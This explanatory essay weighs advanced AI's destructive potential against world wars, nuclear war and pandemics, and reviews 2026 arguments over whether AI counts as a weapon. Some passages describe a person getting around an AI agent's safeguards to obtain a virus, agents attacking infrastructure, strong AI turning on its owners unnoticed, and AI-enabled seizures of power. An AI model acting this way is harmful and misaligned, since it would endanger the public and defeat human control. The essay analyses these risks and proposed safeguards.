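# The destructive potential of advanced AI compared with great-power war and weapons of mass destruction

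## What great-power wars and mass-casualty weapons have done

Some people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could do as much harm as a world war or a nuclear arsenal. Others think this comparison is based on a misunderstanding of AI, because whether a general-purpose technology does good or harm depends on who uses it. The debate often involves AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions, and superintelligence, which would be AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

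Wars and weapons are the benchmarks for this comparison, but they are less exact than people who cite them tend to assume. Death tolls for the same war differ by a factor of three or more depending on who is counted. The toll of a nuclear war today would depend on how much smoke from burning cities reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight, which scientists have debated since the 1980s.

### Great powers and weapons of mass destruction

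A great power is a state that can project military force far beyond its own region and that other states treat as a great power. Nearly every current list includes the United States, China and Russia, but scholars disagree about the rest. A great-power war is a war with great powers on opposing sides, such as either world war. The Korean War of 1950–53 is harder to classify because American and Chinese soldiers fought each other, but not everyone would consider the China of 1950 a great power.

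The usual international definition of a weapon of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined which weapons fell outside its remit. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) records that the commission listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or to the others on the list. The definition can therefore include new technology, but only if it is a weapon with comparable effects. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, had proposed a definition based on effects alone. TIME's *Armaments* reported that it would have covered any device or invention able to kill people and destroy property as widely as a natural disaster such as a famine or an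 earthquake. Lindsay's wording would make it much easier to include AI because it did not require an invention to be a weapon.

American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction far more broadly than the United Nations does. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, as published on the government site govinfo, covers weapons that harm people through toxic chemicals, involve a biological agent or toxin, or are designed to release dangerous radiation. It also covers any "destructive device", which includes explosive bombs, grenades, mines, and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant. The law sets no minimum number of victims, so prosecutors could charge Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, where two homemade bombs killed three people. Saying that AI might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction is a modest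 claim under the American definition but a very large one under the United Nations definition, and only the latter is much use in a comparison with world wars.

### The two world wars

The First World War killed roughly 20 million soldiers and civilians, and the Second World War killed 60 to 80 million, according to Piesing's *Why World War II Was History's Deadliest War* (2026). Those totals include deaths from famine, disease and genocide as well as combat. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of everyone then alive.

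Counts of combatant deaths alone are much lower. Project Mars, political scientist Jason Lyall's dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, records the deaths of more than 7 million soldiers in the First World War and more than 21 million in the Second, according to Voronoi's *Deaths from Conventional Wars (1800–2011)*. Most wars in the dataset killed several thousand soldiers. Our World in Data's *Wars ranked by death toll, 1800-2011* (2024) describes the figures as low estimates, limited to combatants who died in the fighting. Our World in Data's *Deaths in wars by region* (2023) explains that the dataset includes only conflicts with organized militaries, clear front lines and at least 500 deaths, which excludes most guerrilla wars and massacres.

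*War Losses* (2014), by the historian Antoine Prost in 1914-1918-online, shows why such counts differ for the First World War. Prost estimates about 10 million military dead, some 3 million more than the Project Mars figure. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether to include soldiers who died of illness or in captivity. Disease killed about 467,000 Ottoman soldiers, more than battle did, so including them roughly doubles the Ottoman toll. More than 180,000 Russian prisoners died in German camps. Prost counts both groups but leaves out over 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness, many of them from influenza, before crossing the Atlantic. The armies' own records also make counting difficult. Commanders wanted to know how many men could still fight, so they grouped the dead with prisoners and hospital patients as "missing", and they had reasons to play down their losses.

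Nobody registered civilian deaths from the First World War separately, so the figures are close to guesswork. Published estimates for France run from 40,000 to 600,000. The high ones seem to include victims of the 1918 influenza, whom Prost would exclude because he thinks most of them would have caught it anyway. Deaths from hunger are harder to attribute. Germans went short of food because of the Allied blockade, but also because their own government managed supplies badly, so a historian counting the people the war starved has to decide how much of the shortage the war caused. Estimates for the Ottoman Empire run from 2 million to 4.2 million civilian deaths, and the highest explicitly includes the Armenian genocide.

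Civilians made up a much larger share of the dead in the Second World War. *Worldwide Deaths in World War II*, a table from the National WWII Museum in New Orleans, gives 15 million battle deaths and 45 million civilian deaths. Gapminder's *Deaths in wars* uses a total of 65 million and notes that the standard datasets of battle deaths omit indirect deaths, such as those from starvation. The number of Chinese deaths is the largest source of uncertainty. The museum's table says Chinese civilian deaths alone might exceed 50 million, whereas Piesing reports 14 to 20 million Chinese deaths in total.

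The museum's figure of 15 million battle deaths is also hard to reconcile with Project Mars's 21 million, which supposedly covers only deaths in fighting. Estimates of military deaths from all causes, including captivity, range from 21 to 25 million, so the Project Mars figure probably includes many soldiers who died as prisoners or from illness.

"As destructive as a world war" can mean anything from 7 million to 80 million deaths. Totals that include civilians are the fairer standard for AI, because the harms people fear from it, such as pandemics and the failure of basic services, would mostly affect civilians.

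### Atomic bombs, firebombs and gas

The atomic bombs of August 1945 immediately killed about 80,000 people in Hiroshima and about 50,000 in Nagasaki, by Piesing's figures, and tens of thousands more died later from radiation. Estimates for the two cities together, including deaths in the following months, range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. The total is uncertain because both cities lost many of their records, and nobody knew exactly how many soldiers, refugees and Korean laborers were there when the bombs fell.

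On the night of March 9–10, 1945, American bombers burned much of eastern Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries and killed roughly 100,000 people, a death toll comparable to Hiroshima's. The Tokyo raid took about 280 bombers and well over 1,500 tons of bombs, while the attack on Hiroshima took one aircraft and one bomb. The atomic bomb reduced the effort needed to destroy a city, but conventional bombing could already kill as many people in one night.

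Poison gas is also in the United Nations category of weapons of mass destruction, but its recorded toll is much smaller. The usual estimate for the First World War is about 90,000 deaths and more than a million injuries. More than half of those deaths were in the Russian army, for which the figure is very uncertain. The full 90,000 would still be under 1 percent of the war's military dead. Artillery killed far more men, and shells caused 60 percent of wounds in the French army. The gas figure misses some victims. Prost notes that military statistics left out men who died after leaving the army, and that nobody can now distinguish veterans who died from gas from those who died later of cancer or in accidents. The correction would have to be implausibly large to bring gas anywhere near artillery.

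### Attacks by small groups, and pandemics

Groups without state backing have killed very few people with mass-casualty weapons. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and university-trained scientists. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 injured thousands and killed 14, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. Its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody.

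In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the bureau was right, an expert with rare access and years of practice killed five people. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so only people exposed to the spores were harmed.

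The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 50 million people by the most common estimate, though serious estimates range from 17 million to 100 million. A toll of 50 million would be more than twice that of the First World War and close to 3 percent of the world's population at the time. Governments reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19 to the World Health Organization. The organization itself estimated about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 2020 and 2021 alone.

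Deliberate biological attacks by small groups have had death tolls in the single digits, while natural pandemics have killed tens of millions. No group has ever started a pandemic on purpose. This could mean that causing one is much harder than it sounds, or that the danger is real and its worst outcome has not happened yet. There are too few attempts on record to tell which.

### What a nuclear war would do now

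*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is far below the peak of some 70,000 in the mid-1980s and is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 over the year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This also ended the official declarations that had let outsiders check such estimates.

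The blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets. The war could also kill people on other continents if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Because it is dark, it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Less light then reaches the ground, temperatures drop, rainfall declines and harvests fail. In the 1980s researchers named the extreme version of this outcome nuclear winter.

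Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* how nuclear war would affect the food supply. They ran a climate model with six quantities of soot and used the results in models of crops and fisheries. Then they calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. This kills 27 million people directly and leaves about 255 million without food by the end of the second year. With 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), the figures are 127 million and about 2 billion. In the largest case, the United States and its allies fight Russia with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, which kills 360 million people directly and leaves more than 5 billion without food.

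The famine figures depend heavily on the models' assumptions. The quantity of soot was an assumption taken from earlier studies, and nobody has observed a modern city burning after a nuclear explosion. The largest case uses more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2026, so the combatants would have to bring weapons out of storage during the war. A complete stop to trade, with little time for farmers to switch crops, is a pessimistic assumption about how people would respond, though perhaps not an absurd one.

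The dispute about nuclear winter is mainly about whether a great deal of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, found that published studies largely agree that if it did, the world would cool substantially. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly concluded that the soot would get that high, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have mostly doubted it. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from an exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate much. Robock and others replied that the simulated district held far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki do not settle the question either, because only Hiroshima developed a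 firestorm.

Ross thinks that institutional interests explain much of the split. If even a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, there is little reason to launch one, or to build some of the weapons the laboratories make. The astrophysicist Carl Sagan made a similar argument in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore called him a propagandizer. Both sides have such interests, since many of the university scientists want disarmament. These interests are a reason to check each group's assumptions, but they aren't evidence of how high smoke rises.

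The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, proposed four scenarios for future modelers: a war between major nuclear powers using 2,000 warheads, a more limited strategic exchange of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. The committee judged that states would be more likely to use around half their arsenals than all of them. It ran no models, did not connect its scenarios to outcomes, and excluded radioactive fallout. Its main finding was that much remains unknown, especially what modern cities contain that would burn, how fires would spread through rubble, and how people and markets would behave afterwards. Uncertainty accumulates at each step from detonation to famine, so the estimate of famine deaths is the least reliable. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National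 Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". A United Nations scientific panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

On present evidence, the estimates of direct deaths are more certain than those of famine deaths. Xia and colleagues' figure of 360 million direct deaths in the largest war is more than four times the highest estimate for the Second World War. A war on the committee's scale of 2,000 warheads would presumably kill fewer people, though probably still more than any war in history. Famine might add anywhere from relatively few deaths to billions.

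### Four meanings of "as destructive as"

A claim that one thing is as destructive as another could be about the worst case, the expected harm, cost and access, or speed and reversibility. A single nuclear warhead ranks above or below a single pathogen able to cause a pandemic depending on the measure.

The worst case corresponds to destructive potential, the harm a technology could do if someone used it to its full extent. In Xia and colleagues' scenario with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, each weapon kills about half a million people directly, a reasonable figure for one warhead on a large, crowded city. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps a hundred times as many. On this measure the pathogen is clearly worse, unless the one warhead sets off a larger nuclear war.

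Expected harm brings in how likely the event is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm of a success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups try to start a pandemic over a decade, that each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and that a success kills 20 million people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.00001 × 20,000,000, or 2,000 deaths. Suppose also that there is a 2 percent chance that a state fires one warhead at a city in that decade, that the weapon works nine times in ten, and that it kills 500,000 people. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.9 × 500,000, or 9,000 deaths, which makes the warhead the greater danger. If each group's chance of success rises to one in 1,000, the pathogen's expected harm rises to 200,000 deaths and it becomes the greater danger, although it is no deadlier than before. Much of the argument about AI concerns this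 chance of success, the term for which there is the least historical data.

Cost and access limit who can attempt to build these weapons. A nuclear warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only states have ever built one. The American project that produced the first warheads employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Pathogens occur in nature and in many laboratories, and one person with the right training may have been enough to carry out the anthrax letter attacks. Pathogens are therefore more worrying than nuclear weapons when the threat is a small group. Aum Shinrikyo's failures show that this threat can be overstated, since the movement had a laboratory and a dangerous organism but did not produce a working biological weapon, let alone a pandemic.

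People have more time to respond to a pandemic than to a nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and most of its victims die within hours or days. A pandemic takes weeks or months to build, which leaves time to close borders, isolate the sick and develop treatments; the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery. But a pandemic is harder to reverse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but it destroys a limited area, which can recover. Hiroshima had regained its prewar population by the end of the 1950s. A new virus that has spread around the world is usually there for good. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and descendants of the 1918 influenza virus still circulate.

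## The view that capable AI is itself a weapon

In early 2026 several writers argued that sufficiently capable AI is itself a weapon and that governments should treat it as one. Most were responding to a contract dispute in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Their view implies that private companies and the public should not be free to possess such AI.

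People who call AI a weapon may mean that it can carry out an attack, that it shifts the balance of power between states, or that it could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction. These are separate claims. A rifle can carry out an attack, but one more rifle makes no difference to a great power. A dam built to generate electricity can drown a city if it bursts. A nuclear warhead fits all three descriptions, so people who compare AI with nuclear weapons can easily confuse one claim with another.

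### Agents that carry out attacks

In March 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that AI is a weapon because of what it can do. He started from a worry that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised two months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that mass killing takes both motive and ability, that so far only a few highly trained people have had the ability, and that AI could give it to anyone with the motive.

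Smith thinks Amodei did not go far enough. A chatbot could teach or persuade people to do terrible things, but a person still had to carry them out. Smith says AI agents became reliable over the winter of 2025–26 and can carry out such acts themselves. Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets around an agent's safeguards and tells it to obtain a deadly virus from a laboratory. Smith deleted a more detailed version of this scenario in case somebody tried it. Agents might also crash cars, turn industrial robots on people, or send soldiers false reports that they are under attack.

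Americans can own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, and Smith expects AI agents to be more powerful than either. Cars can also kill crowds, but the public may drive them because controlling them as strictly as guns would wreck the economy. Smith concedes that the same reasoning applies to agents, since keeping them from ordinary people would forfeit huge gains in productivity. To explain why nobody has regulated agents as weapons, Smith compares them to passenger jets, which few people saw as destructive until terrorists flew them into buildings on September 11, 2001. Smith thinks a comparable attack with an agent is extremely likely, because people eventually use every technology for destruction.

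Smith is slightly wrong about tanks. Federal law lets an American own a working tank gun after registering it as a destructive device, though some states forbid it. This helps the argument because it shows that there are options between a ban and free sale. Smith complains that the public has agents with "no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control", whereas cars are subject to at least licensing. The economic value of cars is a reason to leave them in public hands, but countries still require driving tests and number plates.

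Cars and airliners are awkward examples for arguing that agents are weapons, though. After the September 2001 attacks, governments strengthened cockpit doors and searched passengers more thoroughly, but they did not reclassify airliners as weapons. The American legal definition of a destructive device covers the pressure cookers that the Boston Marathon bombers packed with explosives, but it excludes any device that nobody designed or redesigned for use as a weapon, such as an ordinary pressure cooker. By this standard a general-purpose agent isn't a weapon, but a version altered to carry out attacks might be. Smith later added to the article a reader's comment that hobbyists' model aircraft led to the drones that now destroy oil refineries. This example fits the distinction, because the drones are weapons and the model aircraft are not, even though they may share many parts.

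Smith could reply that agents differ from cars because they supply skill as well as power. A driver who wants to hit a crowd still has to drive the car, while Smith's teenager needs to supply little more than the wish to do harm. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case, but it makes the agent sound more like an expert accomplice than a weapon.

If AI agents let more people attempt mass killing and raise each attempt's chance of success, expected harm rises whether or not the agents are called weapons. If a teenager used an agent to plan an attack with a virus, the virus would kill people, not the agent. How much expected harm rises depends on who else has to cooperate. The teenager's plan would fail, for example, if the laboratory refused the order.

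Cyberattacks fit the claim about function better, because the software itself does the damage. Some evidence for this emerged after Smith wrote, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, in April 2026. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that major companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. The warning was about the model's abilities rather than an actual attack, and defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

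### Power that a state would not leave in private hands

The argument from strategic weight began in January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He made the same comparison in writing that month. Some supporters of the sales say that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Amodei compares their argument to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

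Amodei argued that chips are the main bottleneck for powerful AI, and that China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. During those years, someone will probably build what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems that outperform human experts. Whoever has it might be able to find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, so Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would still hold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the comparison between chips and nuclear weapons stupid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers who want them.

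The technology analyst Ben Thompson took Amodei's comparison literally in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026). Thompson argues that law rests on force and that nuclear weapons change what force can achieve, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, a company that builds it is building a power base that could rival the American military. The government then has an interest in whether the company may operate at all and on what terms it sells. In his view, either Anthropic leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

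This conclusion depends on AI becoming as powerful as Amodei predicts. Thompson writes that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". Smith accepts the conclusion and explains it in terms of the state's monopoly on force. A government that a private army could defeat cannot enforce its laws or protect anyone. A single nuclear bomb would not let its owner defeat the United States, but it could destroy any one city, which is reason enough to forbid private ownership. A company in sole control of superintelligence would be far more powerful, and Smith says its chief executive would in effect be "Emperor of Earth". Amodei partly agrees. *The Adolescence of Technology* lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, but ranks them below the Chinese government and some other states.

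Erik Torenberg works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, including Anthropic's rival OpenAI. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) asks readers to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945. Robert Oppenheimer telephones as head of the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons. The company has tested an atomic bomb and has two more ready. It will stage a demonstration for Japanese observers, or supply a bomb that disarms itself near a population center, but it won't let Truman use one on a city. It also keeps its own arsenal without that restriction. Torenberg admits that the right answer is not obvious, but thinks anyone who objects to government control has to explain why someone else deserves the power more.

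The story works because McBombalds owns a finished bomb, which has only one use. People disagree about whether AI is like that. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) put a similar challenge to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Thompson pointed out that people use the nuclear comparison to argue for export controls and international cooperation, yet its plainest implication is that private companies should not control the technology. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, so society has to decide which products may leave the building. As an example, he cited Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to test the company's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons and keep that knowledge from spreading.

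Clark's answer suits Anthropic because the company would keep the factory. It also depends on how well the company can separate harmful products from useful ones. Nuclear weapons design is a narrow subject that few customers need, but biology is much harder to separate because a model that speeds up medical research must contain a great deal of knowledge that could also help someone make a weapon.

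AI could matter as much to states as Amodei expects without being a weapon. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders went to war partly to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Oil and steel did much to decide the war that followed, but as fuel and material for weapons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also objected to Ben Thompson's use of the nuclear comparison.

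Steel also shows that a state can tolerate private control of something it needs in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in June, the government returned the mills, and the steelworkers struck for more than seven weeks. Thompson could fairly answer that no steelmaker could have defeated the US Army, but the argument then requires AI to give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or disarm all rivals. An AI company could get such a lead only if its systems could act against an army, for example by disabling its communications or directing better weapons against it. The claim that AI is strategically important enough to count as a weapon would then depend on a claim about what AI can do, for which Thompson offers no separate evidence.

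Thompson's policy recommendations are also hard to reconcile with a literal reading. *Anthropic and Alignment* favors openly available models because the best defense against AI is, in its view, more AI. Thompson also told TBPN, a technology talk show, that the United States should sell China chips a generation or two behind the best. Few people would recommend either policy for warheads. In the same interview, Thompson noted that governments can track and intercept nuclear material far more easily than software, and that AI is so expensive to develop that it is profitable only if companies sell it to everyone. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, needed only one customer. The most sensible reading is that Thompson is showing what follows from Amodei's comparison without fully endorsing it.

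Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Thompson's article slid from predicting what governments will do to defending it. Wiblin (2026) argues that a powerful state's behavior can be predictable and still be wrong. Thompson told TBPN that the article was not a judgment of right and wrong, and that "intolerable" meant intolerable to those in power. Wiblin also doubts that the nuclear comparison explained the government's behavior in the dispute. Officials who believed that companies were building private nuclear weapons would presumably have restrained the whole industry, guarded against leaks to China and asked Congress for new laws. As of March 2026, they had punished one company and signed a contract with its competitor.

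Writers on nuclear policy were still arguing about the comparison that autumn. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, while Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks Cold War ideas still offer lessons. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, take a position between them, drawing lessons about verification and non-use from nuclear history but arguing that countries should learn to govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks.

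### Deaths on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction

The remaining claim is that anything able to kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction belongs in the same class. The United Nations definition rules this out because it covers only weapons, but Franklin Lindsay's rejected wording would allow it because that wording was based only on effects.

A definition of a weapon based on effects alone includes things that are not weapons. The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, so in eight or nine years it kills about as many people as the number of soldiers killed in the First World War. Limiting the definition to single deliberate acts, which are usually what people who worry about AI have in mind, would exclude cars, because they kill a few people at a time and mostly by accident. But it would still include a river. In June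 1938 Chinese troops broke the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese army. By most estimates the flood, and the famine and disease that followed, killed several hundred thousand civilians, more than both atomic bombs combined.

Governments wrote a rule to protect dikes without classifying them as weapons of mass destruction. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations that could release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. By the same reasoning, people who fear AI's effects can argue for strict protection without first proving that AI is a weapon.

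Ben Zweibelson makes the most sweeping claim about AI's effect. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Zweibelson calls AI "the greatest weapon system humans shall ever create themselves". Zweibelson adds in the next sentence that strong AI, meaning roughly superintelligence, "is still theoretical", so the claim is about a future system. Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command but was writing in a personal capacity.

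Zweibelson borrows a comparison from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The first atomic bombs did damage that had previously taken waves of bombers, and seven years later a single hydrogen bomb released more energy than all the bombs of the Second World War. In this comparison, today's AI corresponds to the atomic bomb and strong AI to the hydrogen bomb. Strong AI would be so much more powerful because it can be copied. Once a system can write a doctoral dissertation as good as a person's, its owner can run a thousand copies, then a million, and use what they discover to improve the system. A state that did this first might gain a century of military technology on its rivals in a decade.

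In February 2026, Zweibelson thought AI could not yet write such a dissertation unaided, and cited scores of 42 to 44 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. By November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so systems are moving quickly toward the abilities Zweibelson's argument describes. However, neither the scores nor the dissertations measure deaths, because a million discoveries might include new weapons, but somebody would still have to build and use them.

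Zweibelson is most interested in what the article calls "phantasmal war", in which strong AI would attack a society's shared sense of reality with forged media, cyberattacks and financial chaos until people could no longer tell what was true or whether they were at war. Zweibelson says this would be more devastating than nuclear destruction, but gives no estimate of deaths to support that and illustrates it with fictional scenarios. Zweibelson expects readers to object, and replies in a note that such an AI could easily add nuclear strikes to its campaign. It might, but nuclear weapons would then cause a large share of the deaths.

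Zweibelson also points out that a nuclear bomb does only what people built it to do, whereas strong AI could change its purposes and turn on its owners, perhaps without their noticing. This difference counts against calling strong AI a weapon. Treating something as a weapon mostly means deciding who may hold it, the question Thompson and Torenberg want governments to answer. Giving strong AI to the right government does not make it safe if it can turn on whoever holds it.

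## The view that AI is a general-purpose tool

People who hold the tool view think AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that whoever uses it is responsible for any harm. They can still expect the harm to be great. Power stations are not classed as weapons, but electricity ran the factories that armed both sides in the Second World War.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, wrote in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI is "not a weapon at all". They accept that it might make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire, but argue that training more physicists does too, and governments don't regulate doctorates as they regulate arms. In *AI Am Become Death*, written during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the technology writer M.G. Siegler asked what good use anyone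 has for an atomic bomb, and noted that even the people who fear AI most agree that it has good uses.

Nuclear physics also has good uses, but Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero explain in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that these are easier to separate from the dangerous ones than they are with AI. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium, so governments can help a country build reactors while forbidding it to make the material for a bomb. AI has no such dividing line, since much of the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. This is a good reason not to call AI a weapon, but it also makes the dangerous uses harder to forbid without also forbidding the good ones.

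### Industrialization and its weapons

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel answers Ben Thompson's argument about private power. Patel writes that AI is closer to industrialization, which changed every part of the economy, than to a bomb, which does one thing. He argues that if a technology's importance alone justified taking it over, governments could have seized any factory during the industrial revolution and ruined any manufacturer who refused their terms.

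Industrialization also produced aerial bombing, poison gas and eventually nuclear weapons. Patel says societies dealt with these by restricting particular weapons and uses, without giving the state control of industry as a whole. He wants AI handled the same way, with bans on destructive acts that would be unacceptable if a person did them, such as cyberattacks, and laws that stop governments from using AI to build a surveillance state.

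The history of controlling weapons is less encouraging than that of controlling factories. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use poison gas in war, but Italy used it in Ethiopia ten years later and Iraq used it in the 1980s. A treaty banning its possession took effect only in 1997, but it has worked much better, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians in 1923, but governments never adopted them, and the United States firebombed Tokyo in 1945. Bans on industrial weapons have worked, but some came decades after the weapons had killed very large numbers of people.

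With nuclear weapons, the United States went further than banning particular uses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the sole owner of the country's fissile material, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Patel could call this a narrow exception, since the government took over one material and left the rest of industry alone. Ben Thompson could reply that the most capable AI models deserve the same exception. Comparing AI to industrialization doesn't settle the disagreement, because industrialization produced both steel mills and enriched uranium.

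Patel also argues that Anthropic had no monopoly. The government said it needed the company's technology for national security, but it could have signed a voluntary contract with one of about half a dozen competitors. He thinks the department could reasonably have refused Anthropic's terms, because an army should not depend on a supplier who can cut it off, but he objects to the government's attempt to destroy the company for refusing to sell.

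Patel agrees, however, that a company should not remain private if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and its lead was too large for anyone to overcome. He and Thompson therefore disagree mainly about whether any company will gain such a lead. Patel expects many competing suppliers, and the market has looked like that so far. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best public models that companies keep on their own servers. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, where a decisive lead would probably appear first.

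Competition between suppliers protects against a monopoly but does nothing to prevent misuse. If one company refuses a dangerous customer, another may accept, and nobody can refuse a customer who has already downloaded a model. Patel gives the example of mass surveillance. He estimates that an AI model could examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Even if the three leading companies refused, another supplier would eventually agree.

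Patel concludes that AI favors governments that want to control their populations, since they already have a monopoly on violence and would gain workers who never question orders. He would still forbid that use rather than regulate AI more widely. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that officials could use them to punish a company whose model criticizes tariffs or refuses an illegal order. Patel admits that he does not know how to design a regulator that would be safe from such abuse.

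### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They use the word to mean that people and institutions will decide what AI does to society, as they did with earlier inventions. The view is now a standard position in policy debates, and FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) lists it alongside the beliefs that AI is overhyped and that superintelligence is coming.

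Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from acquiring that power. They suggest methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and shutting it down automatically if it crosses a safety limit.

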